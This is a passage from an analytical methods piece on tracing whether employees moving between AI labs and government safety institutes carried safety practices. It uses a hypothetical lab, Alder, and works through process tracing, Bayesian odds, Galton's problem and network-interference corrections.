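The result depends heavily on *p₀*. If the same 2.2 points applied to a policy that only 2% of cities had, the move would account for 52% of the matches. Nobody has shown that the effect would be the same size for such a rare policy, and the industries in the study are broad categories that many cities favour for their own reasons. Even so, an evaluator should begin by doubting that a carrier caused a safeguard that most similar organisations were adopting at the time, and take the possibility much more seriously when the safeguard was rare or had an odd detail in it. For example, Alder's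 exact figure of two weeks is better evidence of a carrier's influence than the general practice of testing before release.

### Alike without copying

Organisations can become alike even if nobody moves between them. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in an established field end up so similar. They attributed some of the similarity to pressure from governments and other bodies that the organisations depend on, and some to copying when managers are unsure what to do. They traced another part to the professions. Future managers study the same subjects at similar universities and join the same associations, and in both they learn what a competent organisation does. Employers then recruit from the same few places and from one another, and promote by similar standards. As a result, people in similar posts at different organisations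 become almost interchangeable and tend to solve a problem the same way.

Suppose Pettit and the head of testing at Birch had the same doctoral supervisor, who taught every student to allow two weeks for outside review. Their employers' rules would match even if neither had met anyone from the other company, and a list of job moves between Alder and Birch would not reveal the common source. People in AI have similar ties. For example, Carlsmith and Christiano both had roles at Open Philanthropy.

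DiMaggio and Powell offered a theory, with predictions but no sample or effect size. One prediction is that an organisation will resemble others in its field more closely the more it relies on academic credentials in choosing staff. So their paper can't tell an evaluator how much similarity to expect from training alone. The studies of scientists and Chinese leaders do help with one point. Training that ended decades ago cannot easily explain a resemblance that grows when a person arrives and fades when the person leaves, so the effects in those studies probably come on top of shared training. (In general, separating influence from similarity is hard, as Shalizi and Thomas showed.)

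### What stays behind

Research on stock analysts points the other way. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) studied 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. When a bank hired a star from elsewhere, the star's performance dropped by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The group around the star also worked less well, and the bank's market value fell.

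Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008) that performance fell most for analysts who moved alone and for those who joined firms with weaker capabilities. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years. Those who moved to better firms, or who brought colleagues with them, showed no significant decline. Much of what looked like personal talent therefore came from a team and its resources. However, investors' votes in a magazine survey decided who counted as a star, so some of the decline may reflect lost visibility instead of worse analysis.

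These findings are compatible with the ones about scientists, because Azoulay and colleagues counted the use of old ideas, while Groysberg and colleagues measured new work. Both can happen at once, and for safeguards they probably do. Pettit can rewrite Alder's rule from memory because it is only a few lines long. But testing whether a model gives away instructions for making a pathogen takes biologists, software and good access to the model, which she can't bring with her. The institute's protocol could therefore match Alder's almost word for word yet catch far fewer problems. To credit a carrier with the protection as well as the document, an evaluator needs evidence that the testing worked after the move.

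Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a working team, like the analysts who moved with their teams and lost little. Most other moves on the public record are closer to those of analysts who moved alone.

### Which conditions hold in AI

Authority seems to favour transfer more reliably than fame. The Chinese officials who changed policy had the power to do so, because city party secretaries outrank mayors and have the final say on many important decisions. Lin and colleagues found nearly twice the effect for young secretaries as for old ones, and a similar gap between more and less educated ones, so the effect does not depend on long service. Among the scientists, the most cited, best funded and most inventive had no larger effect than the rest of the elite, but their part in the work did seem to matter. Papers on which the mover was first or last author, and so had probably done the experiments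 or run the laboratory, gained 0.077 citations a year at the new place. Papers with the mover in the middle of the list gained 0.047, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

This supports scoring people on both their knowledge and their power. Anthropic's founders would score highly on both for the practices they had worked on at OpenAI, but a junior engineer joining a company of thousands may have almost no power.

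Know-how that is hard to write down should also travel better with people, because a reader can't get it from a document. Consistent with this, Azoulay and colleagues found that after a scientist moved away, later patents from the old area cited the scientist's patents less, by 0.121 citations a year, even though the text was as public as before. They suggest that companies need to talk to scientists to turn findings into products. This is plausible, but the decline may have begun almost four years before the move.

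Anyone can read a frontier safety framework without hiring its author. Getting a model to reveal its dangerous abilities takes skill, and companies keep some of their methods secret. Staff moves should therefore matter more for government testing than for the existence of frameworks. But moves may matter even for published work. Moving helped scientists' papers from 1995 to 2003 about four times as much as it helped earlier papers, although the internet had made papers easier to find. Azoulay and colleagues warn that other things also changed in those years.

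Song and colleagues found that employers learn more from hiring when the expertise is new to them, and the safety institutes fit that finding. The British Taskforce began with one frontier AI researcher, so almost everything it knew about frontier models had to come from outside. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety researchers when they wrote their frameworks, so they probably learned less from an additional hire.

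Yi and colleagues found that practices spread more easily between similar institutions, and a government institute is not much like an AI company. A company can have a rule about when to delay its own model, but an institute that tests other people's models has to rewrite that rule before using it, so its version may not look like the original. Comparing texts would then miss some real transfers. Chinese local governments also rewrote central policies heavily when they adopted them. The average similarity between a central document and its local version was only 0.141, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

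Competition may limit how much practices transfer between the companies. Luo and colleagues found that two Chinese leaders had less similar policies when their backgrounds made them rivals for promotion, perhaps because neither wanted to improve the other's record. The effect was tiny. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity of background went with a 0.2% drop in policy similarity, while similar local incomes went with a 2.5% rise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind face much the same problems, which probably influences their practices more than competition does.

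The analogy with officials is weakest on selection. Chinese party committees assign officials to posts, sometimes to the officials' surprise, while AI researchers and their employers choose each other, often because each already knows the other's views. Selection therefore probably explains more of a raw match between a hire and a safeguard in AI than of one in Lin and colleagues' data.

AI labs' frameworks also spread faster than Chinese policies, which took an average of 5.38 years to reach half of the places that eventually adopted them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which left little time for a new hire to change anyone's mind. The field is also so small that the institute could have phoned Alder to ask how its rule worked, without hiring anyone.

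## Testing whether a move carried a practice

The studies of Chinese officials give a rate for the average move, but an evaluator usually has to judge a single move. That requires evidence from inside the case, and political scientists call the search for it process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines the method as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that helps an investigator choose between explanations. The paper teaches it with a Sherlock Holmes story.

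### Five questions about one move

For one move and one safeguard, the evaluator asks these questions in order:

1. Did the person know the practice before moving?
2. Did the new role give the person power over it?
3. Did the adopter lack the practice before the person arrived?
4. Does the adopted version share arbitrary details with the old one, beyond what any sensible design would contain?
5. Do documents or participants credit the person?

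The first two answers should already be in the record of moves, since they match the knowledge and power columns of the exposure score. If either is no, the evaluator can stop. The last two questions take much longer to answer, so it makes sense to ask them only when the first two answers are yes.

Japan's first telegraph service is a clear case of a carried practice. The government hired British technicians to introduce the telegraph and asked them to write the regulations for its daily operation. According to Westney, quoted in Page's *Future Governance and the Literature on Policy Transfer and Lesson Drawing* (2000), they reproduced the structure of the British service as closely as they could. They knew the British system, and Japan had no earlier telegraph service. Japan hired them for their engineering, so selection can explain why it got a telegraph but hardly why the service had a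 British structure.

Knowing about a practice is, by itself, weak evidence that someone carried it. Sir Peter Kemp, who set up the Next Steps reform of the British civil service, knew how Sweden arranged its government agencies. Page notes that people have treated this as evidence that he probably borrowed from Sweden. He may have, but the same reasoning would credit any official with carrying a practice he had only read about.

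The second question should cover who set the task as well as who wrote the text. Page distinguishes the policy entrepreneur, who finds a practice and persuades others to adopt it, from the salaried employee, who is told to study practices elsewhere. Kawaji Toshiyoshi, the head of Tokyo's police, was an employee in this sense, because Japan sent him to Europe in 1872 to study the French police as a basis for reform. If the institute's director had already decided on testing in December, Joan Pettit was in the same position.

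The third question needs a separate answer for each part of the practice, because an institute may have planned to test models but not to delay their release. Earlier drafts, budget requests, minutes and job advertisements are useful sources. Published policies are a poor guide, since a company can run tests for years before it publishes anything about them.

The fourth question relies on the same reasoning as a teacher who catches copying by comparing students' wrong answers, since right answers will match anyway. A shared detail is stronger evidence of copying if few organisations would choose it on their own. If a quarter of organisations writing such a rule from scratch would pick two weeks, the match between Alder and the institute is at most four times likelier if the institute copied than if it didn't. For a detail that only one organisation in fifty would choose, a match could be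 up to fifty times likelier. Two weeks is a round number, so it is probably closer to the first case. Alder also published it in January, so anyone could have copied it. The best evidence would be a shared detail that Alder never published, such as an odd internal name for a stage of testing or a mistake in a scoring formula.

The lack of a match is weaker evidence, because people can change a practice when they bring it to a new place. Rudolf von Gneist held up English local government as an example for Germany, but Page calls his understanding of it "eccentric" in places. A German reform based on his account might not have closely resembled the English system.

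Credits need some suspicion too. Governments sometimes cite foreign examples after the fact, Page warns, to support proposals that owe little to them. An institute might likewise cite a respected company to make its own protocol look better established. A credit is worth more if it dates from before anyone outside was paying attention, or if the person giving it loses by it, as a director would by admitting that the idea was Pettit's. (Anthropic's policy contains real credits, which the worked case on frontier safety frameworks examines.)

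### Clues that rule out and clues that nearly prove

Collier sorts clues by what an investigator can conclude from them. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to stay under consideration, but passing proves little. Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves the hypothesis, but failing weakens it only modestly, since many guilty people are not found holding a gun.

In the Holmes story "Silver Blaze", a racehorse trainer named Straker dies from a blow to the head, and an outsider named Simpson is a suspect. That night, someone drugs the stable boy with opium hidden in a curry, and only a member of Straker's household could have put it there. Collier treats the curry as a hoop test that the hypothesis of Simpson's guilt fails, and as a smoking gun for the hypothesis that the plot began in Straker's household.

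The first three questions about a move are hoop tests. If Pettit had never seen Alder's rule, she could not have brought it with her, but others knew the rule too, so her knowing it doesn't show that she did. The fourth and fifth can be smoking guns if the shared detail is odd enough or the credit specific enough. Otherwise they are what Collier calls straws in the wind, clues that shift opinion a little in one direction. How a clue is classified can depend on the investigator's assumptions. For example, Straker had a surgical knife on him, and whether it nearly proves that he meant to injure the horse depends on how strange one thinks it is for a trainer to carry one.

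Holmes concludes that the horse killed Straker. Most of the direct evidence against the horse is weak, and the case depends largely on having eliminated the human suspects. That elimination works only if the list of suspects is complete.

### Routes that need no job move

A practice can reach an organisation in several ways without anyone changing jobs. An evaluator has to rule out all of them to conclude by elimination that someone who moved there brought the practice.

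| Rival channel | What to look for | What would favour a carrier instead |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers and policies | Citations, or wording close to the public text | Details that appeared only in internal versions |
| Papers written jointly by several labs | Staff of both organisations among the authors or in the acknowledgements | Details missing from the paper |
| Industry forums | Shared guidance, and several members adopting at about the same time | An adopter that did not belong to the forum |
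| Government requests | The request's own wording, or a common deadline | An adopter that got no request, or did more than the request asked |
| Shared funders | Grant conditions, and the same practice at other grantees | Other grantees without the practice |
| Training programmes | Former students using the practice at unconnected organisations | A practice newer than the training |

Policies spread between countries in similar ways. Page describes international bodies such as the World Bank promoting models of good practice, and lenders making a practice a condition of a loan. In the same way, a funder that requires safety testing from everyone it supports could produce a dozen similar protocols.

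The best-documented channel of this kind in AI safety is the May 2023 paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, in which Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities and for a tendency to use them harmfully. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind and two at OpenAI. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center were also authors, and the rest came from GovAI, universities and other non-profits. So people at all three of the largest companies put their names to the same proposals without anyone having to change jobs.

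Shevlane and colleagues recommended delaying or pausing training when test results are worrying enough, assessing risks before release, and letting outside researchers examine the model. They urged developers to write internal policies for responding to the results. They also suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum length for testing before release, including the time outsiders get with the model. If Alder and the institute were real and their staff had read the paper, both could easily have come up with a compulsory wait. But the paper gives no number of days, so the shared two weeks would still need another explanation.

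The exchange of ideas had begun before the paper came out. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants in an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous abilities, both in February 2023. Jade Leung, a co-author then at OpenAI, helped organise the workshop. They also thank 22 people by name for comments. Anyone who moved between these organisations after that February may have joined one where people already knew the general idea, so the first question is almost useless for identifying who carried a practice.

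However, signing a paper is not the same as adopting a safeguard. The authors signed as individuals, and a researcher who recommends a policy may have no power to make an employer write one. The paper shows that someone at each company knew the proposals and supported them. It does not show where the proposals originated, because the Alignment Research Center and Google DeepMind were already building tests of this kind.

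The channels can also work together. Christiano's name was on the paper a few months before the British Taskforce and Anthropic announced his roles there, so he could have passed on its proposals both as an author and as an adviser. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits later work with showing that rival explanations don't have to exclude one another. One way to handle this is to treat each mixture as its own hypothesis, such as "mostly the paper, with some help from Pettit".

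### Adding up the clues

To combine clues that point in different directions, an evaluator can put rough numbers on them. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, set out how to do this with Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form works on odds:

*odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (chance of the clue if the practice was carried ÷ chance of the clue if it was not)*

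Suppose the evaluator starts with a 30% chance that Pettit carried the practice to the institute, or odds of 3 to 7. The institute's protocol credits Alder by name, which the evaluator judges ten times as likely if she carried the practice than if she did not. Pettit also had a drafting role, but this is only twice as likely if she carried it, because a new hire who knew about testing would probably get drafting work anyway. Then an internal draft turns up that predates her appointment. The evaluator judges this six times as likely if she did not carry the practice, since an institute that got the idea from her would seldom already have a draft.

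| Clue | Multiply the odds by | Odds, carried to not carried | Chance that Pettit carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| Named credit to Alder | 10 | 30 to 7 | 81% |
| Drafting role | 2 | 60 to 7 | 90% |
| Draft older than the hire | 1/6 | 10 to 7 | 59% |

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. The same clues raise the earlier estimate from 6% to about 17% for a common policy, and from 52% to about 78% for a rare one. Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several starting estimates, or reporting only the ratios and letting readers choose their own starting estimate.

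Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that finding one doesn't change how much another is worth. That could easily be false here. If Pettit drafted the protocol, she may have written the acknowledgements too, and she might thank her old team out of politeness even if the whole plan was the director's. Once the evaluator knows that she was the drafter, thanks to her old team may be only three times as likely if she carried the practice as if she didn't. The three ratios are then 3, 2 and 1/6, which multiply to one, so the evaluator is back at 30%. Fairfield and Charman therefore tell analysts to judge each clue given those already counted.

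They also advise comparing a hypothesis with named rivals instead of the vague alternative "not carried". In their example, the police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it.

The credit to Alder has the same weakness, because the institute's staff could have credited Alder after reading its published rule. Suppose the evaluator splits the 70% for "not carried" into 20% for reading the rule and 50% for no link to Alder. Suppose also that the chance of a credit is 50% if Pettit brought the rule or her colleagues read it, and 2% if there was no link. The credit then raises the chance that Pettit carried the rule from 30% to 58%, compared with 81% in the table. It raises the chance that the rule came from Alder by either route from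 50% to 96%. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the rule came from Alder therefore needs little more evidence, but one who needs to know whether Pettit carried it should look for a detail that Alder never published.

If the old draft provides for testing but has no compulsory wait, it is strong evidence against Pettit as the source of the testing but hardly any evidence against her as the source of the wait. The evaluator should therefore calculate the probability separately for each part, and may well get about 59% for the testing and 90% for the wait.

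Collier's kinds of clue fit the same arithmetic. Suppose the credit is 50% likely if Pettit carried the practice and 5% likely if she did not, which gives the ratio of ten in the table. Finding no credit would lower the starting 30% only to 18%, so the credit behaves like a smoking gun. Fairfield and Charman think the named tests are unnecessary because evidence differs only in degree. They are probably right about the logic, but the hoop tests are still a quick way to discard moves before anyone guesses at ratios.

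Nobody can look up these ratios, and Fairfield and Charman concede that assigning them in qualitative research involves a good deal of arbitrariness. *Understanding Bayesianism* responds to critics of the approach with a more positive view of its benefits. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, Bennett (2022) passes on a colleague's defence that explicit numbers expose judgments analysts had to make anyway. That seems fair. It would be silly to publish 59% as a finding, but two evaluators who disagree about Pettit can compare their ratios and may find that they differ only over how to read the old draft.

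### Why patterns across organisations can't replace the clues

Testing a single move this way takes a lot of work. A strong pattern of similar safeguards among organisations that exchange staff would be much easier to check for, but it wouldn't prove that staff carried the safeguards, because the pattern would look much the same if they hadn't.

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), the economist Charles Manski used the name "reflection problem" for the difficulty of telling whether people in a group behave alike because they influence one another or because they are similar and face similar circumstances. His lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) compares this to watching a person and their mirror image move almost together. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image moved the person,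 the person moved the image, or something else moved both.

The problem is worst when whatever puts people in a group also affects their behaviour. In an earlier version of the 1993 paper, Manski (1991) gives the example of a researcher who knows each student's ability, ethnicity and marks. If the researcher assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the marks fit a theory in which students match their group and ability has no direct effect. If the researcher instead assumes that only ethnicity defines the groups, and that both traits can affect marks directly, the same marks fit a theory in which the group has no effect.

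OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind form a group because they build some of the most capable models, which is also a good reason to test for dangerous abilities. Their behaviour would therefore fit both a theory that each company follows the other two and a theory that each responds to its own models. Manski adds that nobody can infer influence from behaviour without knowing each organisation's reference group, meaning the group whose behaviour might affect its own. For a safety institute, that could be the companies it tests, other institutes or its own government, and nobody could tell which from its safeguards alone.

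Shalizi and Thomas reach a similar conclusion about networks in which the analyst knows exactly who is linked to whom. In their example, Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey because Joey inspired him, because a shared love of thrills made them friends, or because both are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example matters. An observer who sees only that friends jump cannot tell which explanation is right, even after seeing thousands of pairs, as long as the trait behind the friendship stays hidden.

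Even if staff move only from Alder to the institute, and the institute's rules follow Alder's more closely than Alder's follow the institute's, the moves may not have influenced the rules. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. In about 77% of them, the apparent influence was still stronger in the expected direction. This can happen when the people named as friends differ systematically from the people who name them, much as AI companies differ from the institutes that hire from them.

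They also show that an analyst can separate influence from similarity by observing either the hidden traits that affect behaviour or the hidden traits that create the links. Judging whether the available data capture enough of those traits takes knowledge of the subject, and no statistical technique can yet settle it. A job advertisement or the minutes of a hiring meeting may show which trait made the institute want to hire Pettit and so created that link. Manski likewise concludes that experiments and people's own statements about why they acted must keep an important role, because behaviour alone is too weak a basis for strong conclusions. AI researchers won't be randomly assigned to employers, so the evidence has to come from statements and from documents that can confirm or contradict them. For the institute's protocol, the most useful document would probably be the last internal draft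 from before Pettit arrived, and the most useful witness would be whoever wrote it.

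## Correcting comparisons between adopters

An evaluator who has traced the staff moves can use them to correct the comparison test. The test gives Alder little credit if several organisations adopted the safeguard without Alder, because it would then have come anyway. Suppose that the government institute, Birch, and two more companies called Cedar and Elm have adopted the two-week rule since Alder published it. Their adoption is strong evidence that something was pushing all of them, such as public worry or the prospect of regulation, only if the four decided separately.

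### Galton's objection

Anthropologists ran into the same difficulty in the 1880s. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples, hoping to infer "causes acting over the whole range of mankind". One custom forbade a husband and his wife's relatives to look at or speak to one another, and another named parents after their children, as in "father of Mary". Tylor found the two customs together among 14 peoples, where chance might have produced four, and took this as a sign that they were connected.

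Francis Galton, a pioneer of statistics, heard Tylor present the paper and objected that peoples can share customs because they borrowed them or inherited them from the same ancestors. The journal printed his comment as *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) reports his point that customs with a common source are "duplicate copies" of one original. If most of the 14 peoples descended from one that happened to have both customs, the coincidence occurred once and Tylor counted it many times. Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem.

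Organisations can borrow practices by hiring, and one can descend from another in a loose sense, as Anthropic did when a team from OpenAI founded it. Naroll's *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem* distinguishes purely "historical" associations, which spread by contact, from purely "functional" ones, which arise from a shared need, and from mixtures of the two. For AI safeguards, a mixture is most likely, because the companies face similar dangers and also hire one another's staff.

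Researchers who compare countries still often ignore the links between them. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 100 highly cited studies of economic development or cultural values. Only 42% of the development studies and 8% of the values studies tried to allow for these links in at least one analysis. Claessens and colleagues then simulated 236 nations in which two traits had no effect on each other but nearby nations resembled one another. When the resemblance was strong, an ordinary analysis found a relationship up to 77% of the time, against the 5% expected by chance. They also reanalysed 12 published correlations with the links included, and six became compatible with no relationship.

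### What four adoptions are worth

Suppose that general pressure either is or is not enough to spread the two-week rule. If it is enough, each organisation adopts the rule with probability 0.8, whatever Alder does. If it is not, each adopts with probability 0.3, perhaps because someone there happens to think of it. A single adoption is then 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely if pressure is enough. If the four organisations decided independently, the ratios multiply:

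*(0.8 / 0.3)⁴ ≈ 51*

So the four adoptions favour general pressure by about 51 to 1. An evaluator who started with even odds would now be 98% sure that the rule would have spread without Alder.

But three of the four, all except Elm, had carriers. Pettit went to the institute, Birch had the consultant on its advisory panel, and Cedar hired someone from Alder's safety team. If these carriers were so persuasive that their organisations would have been equally likely to adopt whether or not pressure was enough, each of those adoptions has a ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. That leaves only Elm's adoption, with a ratio of about 2.7 to 1, and lowers the evaluator's estimate from 98% to 73%.

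The correction removes evidence for general pressure without adding any against it. Alder may still have been unnecessary, but the evaluator has less evidence of that than the four adoptions seemed to provide. Tracing can also restore an adoption as a separate case. If minutes show that the institute's director decided on testing in December, before Alder published anything, the institute again counts as a separate case on whether to test, and the ratio for testing rises to about 7 to 1. It does not count as a separate case on the two weeks or the compulsory wait if Pettit chose those.

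The four organisations are also on the list only because they adopted the rule, and leaving out organisations that did not adopt a safeguard will nearly always make it look inevitable. If a fifth company faced the same pressure, had no carrier and did not adopt the rule, that outcome would have a probability of 0.2 if pressure is enough and 0.7 if it is not, a ratio of about 0.29. Combined with Elm's ratio of 2.7, this gives about 0.76, so the evidence would lean slightly against general pressure.

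The result also depends heavily on the guesses of 0.8 and 0.3. If organisations would adopt the rule half the time even without enough pressure, four independent adoptions favour pressure by less than 7 to 1, before any correction for carriers.

### Moves that nobody recorded

Now take an evaluator who has looked for carriers at all four organisations and found none. The ratio is still 51 to 1, but only if the record is complete, and records of staff moves seldom are. Suppose that each adopter has a chance *h* of having had a carrier whom the record missed, and that an organisation with a carrier adopts the rule 90% of the time under either hypothesis. The ratio becomes

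*[(0.8 × (1 − h) + 0.9 × h) / (0.3 × (1 − h) + 0.9 × h)]⁴*

The last column of the table is for a sceptical evaluator who started with a 25% chance that general pressure was enough.

| Chance of a hidden carrier at each adopter | Chance of adoption if pressure is enough | Chance of adoption if it is not | Ratio for four adoptions | Chance that pressure is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 51 | 94% |
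| 25% | 0.825 | 0.45 | 11 | 79% |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 4 | 57% |
| 75% | 0.875 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 38% |

The sceptic's verdict changes when *h* is about 59%, where the last column crosses 50%. The most useful result to report is that general pressure is the more likely explanation unless each adopter had more than about a 59% chance of a carrier whom the record missed. Readers who know the companies can judge whether that is plausible, even if they have no opinion about the 0.3. An evaluator who wants a ratio of at least 10 to 1 before drawing a firm conclusion needs *h* to be below about 28%. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* applies the same kind of check to randomised trials in which a treatment may leak between participants.

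Leaving *h* at zero until a hidden carrier turns up is less cautious than it may seem, because it assumes that a company which hires from the same small pool as its rivals has never hired anyone who mattered. Bromham and colleagues make a similar point about cultures, calling it radical to assume that they are unrelated, since that means expecting the Netherlands to be no more like Belgium than like Zimbabwe.

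One way to estimate *h* is to compile two lists of movers from different sources, such as staff pages and the author lists of technical reports. Suppose the first has 20 people who left Alder, the second has 15, and 10 appear on both. The second list includes half of the people on the first, so it probably includes about half of all movers, which makes about 30 in total. The two lists together name 25, so about five are missing. If those five each joined one of ten organisations, and one in five had both the knowledge and the power to carry the rule, each organisation has roughly a 10% chance of having a hidden carrier. The ratio for four adoptions is then about 26. This estimate probably makes the record look more complete than it is, because prominent people are more likely to appear on both lists, and so the lists tend to miss the same people.

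Two of the table's assumptions push the ratio in opposite directions. The first, that hidden carriers turn up independently at each adopter, raises it. A single adviser might have worked for all four, much as Paul Christiano had ties to several organisations at once. A 10% chance of such a shared adviser, with no other hidden carriers, cuts the ratio from 51 to about 6. A separate 25% chance of a hidden carrier at each organisation lowers it less. An evaluator should therefore worry more about missing one shared adviser than about missing a few unconnected carriers.

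The table also assumes that carriers succeed 90% of the time, which is high given how little the average move seemed to change among Chinese officials. If a carrier instead raised the chance of adoption only from 0.3 to 0.5 when pressure was not enough, and made no difference when it was, the ratio with *h* at 50% would be 16 instead of 4. The table therefore suits carriers with real authority, such as a head of testing, better than junior recruits.

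### Comparing changes over time

Safeguards can also improve by degrees, so an evaluator may compare how much two organisations improved. Suppose Alder sets up a safety team and an evaluator wants to know how much the team improved Alder's testing. Over two years, Alder rises from 0 to 10 on a ten-point score for testing practice, while Birch, which has no such team, rises from 0 to 6. The difference-in-differences estimate of the team's effect is therefore 10 − 6 = 4 points.

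Tracing then shows that 4 of Birch's 6 points came through people from Alder's team. Without them, Birch would have risen by only 2, so the corrected effect on Alder is 10 − 2 = 8, twice the simple comparison's estimate. Mealli and Viviens's formula gives the same answer, because an effect of 8 on Alder minus an effect of 4 on Birch equals the 4 that the simple comparison found.

The credit should also include Birch's 4 points. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* separates a treatment's direct effect on those who receive it from its indirect effect on others, and adds the two to get the total. Alder's team has a direct effect of 8 and an indirect effect of 4, so its total effect is 12. An evaluator judging how much a donor achieved by funding the team would want the total.

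The scores alone could never have produced this correction. One simple model in the same review makes each unit's outcome depend on its own treatment and on the share of its neighbours that are treated. For Alder and Birch, it would be

*score = α + β × (has a safety team) + γ × (share of linked organisations with a team)*

With α = 2, β = 8 and γ = 4, Alder scores 2 + 8 = 10 and Birch scores 2 + 4 = 6. But α = 6, β = 4 and γ = 0 give the same scores. In the second version, general pressure added 6 points to both companies' scores, the team added 4 to Alder's, and nothing spilled over to Birch. Two scores can't determine three unknowns, so only evidence from inside Birch can show which version is right.

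That evidence will be uncertain, so the evaluator should show how the estimate changes with it. Each of Birch's points that came through carriers adds a point to Alder's direct effect, so if carriers brought between 2 and 5 of them, the effect is between 6 and 9. The evaluator should also exclude from the 4 points any that Birch would have reached without help by the end of the two years. If there is one such point, the spillover is 3 and the effect is 7.

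An error in the other direction is also possible. The review distinguishes treatment spillover, where one unit's treatment directly affects another, from outcome spillover, where the second unit responds to the first one's outcome. In its example, a teenager who sees an advertisement for designer clothes might share it with a friend, or the friend might never see it but like the teenager's new clothes. Similarly, Birch could get better at testing by hiring from Alder's team or by noticing that Alder had started to test more carefully. A record of staff moves covers only the hiring. If Birch's other 2 points came from imitating what Alder published, the effect on Alder is 10.

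### How many separate cases there are

Survey researchers have a quick formula for cases that partly repeat one another. Ten people from one household are worth less to a pollster than ten strangers, because their answers tend to agree. For *n* adopters, the effective number of independent ones is

*n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

where *r* is the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if they behave independently and 1 if each is a perfect copy of the others. The formula comes from the variance of an average, a measure of how much the average would bounce around by chance. Averaging *n* independent cases divides the variance by *n*. Correlation between them multiplies the result by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the average of many linked cases is as noisy as the average of a few separate ones.

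Five adopters with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent adopters (5 ÷ 3.4). Adding adopters barely raises this effective number, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*. A hundred adopters with the same correlation would count as less than 1.7. A long list of companies with similar policies may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks, but the formula can mislead in several ways.

An evaluator can't estimate *r* from a list of adopters alone, because every organisation on it adopted the safeguard, so there is no variation to measure. They need other evidence, such as how often the same organisations agreed about earlier safeguards. Even then, some of the agreement will come from facing the same dangers, which is the general pressure the evaluator is trying to detect, so discounting all of it would discard good evidence.

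The formula also assumes that every pair of adopters is equally correlated. Suppose four of the five copied one another exactly and the fifth knew none of them. Six of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other four have 0. The average is 0.6, so the formula gives 1.5 again. An evaluator who knows who copied whom can count the four copies once and the fifth adopter once, for a total of two.

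The formula's worst mistake is that it ignores where a linked group got the rule, and always counts the group as at least one case. That is right if the group got the rule from a workshop that had nothing to do with Alder, since the workshop is one instance of the rule appearing without Alder. But if the group got it from Alder, it is no evidence of what would have happened without Alder. For the institute, Birch, Cedar and Elm, with the first three perfectly correlated, the average correlation is 0.5 and the formula gives 1.6 cases, whereas the ratio of 2.7 to 1 rested on Elm alone. An evaluator with a decent record of staff moves should therefore prefer the ratios, and use the formula when there is only a rough idea of how connected the adopters are.

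### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to treat connected organisations as one case. This suits a group with one origin and needs no probabilities, but it leaves far fewer cases. *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress* notes that researchers who merge countries into world regions are left with six to ten data points, and that correlations from such small samples are unreliable and often exaggerated. The problem is worse in frontier AI, where shared staff and advisers link so many organisations that strict grouping could easily leave a single case.

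Grouping does not remove all the links either. Bromham and colleagues point out that cultures within one region still resemble their closest relatives most. In simulations by Claessens and colleagues, grouping by continent cut the worst rate of false findings only from 77% to 35% and made real relationships harder to detect.

Another remedy is to keep only organisations with weak connections to Alder and to one another. Anthropologists tried this by compiling a standard sample of 186 cultures, chosen to avoid closely related ones. Bromham and colleagues report that about half of the variables in the sample still show signs of shared descent or proximity. For AI safeguards, the evaluator can rank possible comparison organisations by their exposure score from Alder, including indirect routes, and use those with the lowest scores. However, these organisations may be nothing like Alder.

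Modelling exposure keeps every organisation in the comparison and describes how each one was exposed. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) did this for experiments that used one lottery to choose which groups would host a treatment and another to choose who in those groups would receive it. They could compare untreated people in groups where many others were treated to untreated people in groups where few were. This works if influence stays inside each group, but in AI it would not stay inside national groups, since Christiano advised the British Taskforce and then joined the American institute.

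*Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) extended the approach to networks that don't divide neatly into groups. It uses an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts every possible pattern of treatments into a few kinds of exposure for each person. It assumes that a person's outcome is the same under any two patterns that give them the same exposure. For example, a mapping might record only whether someone was treated and whether any of their friends were, which reduces an unmanageable number of potential outcomes to four per person.

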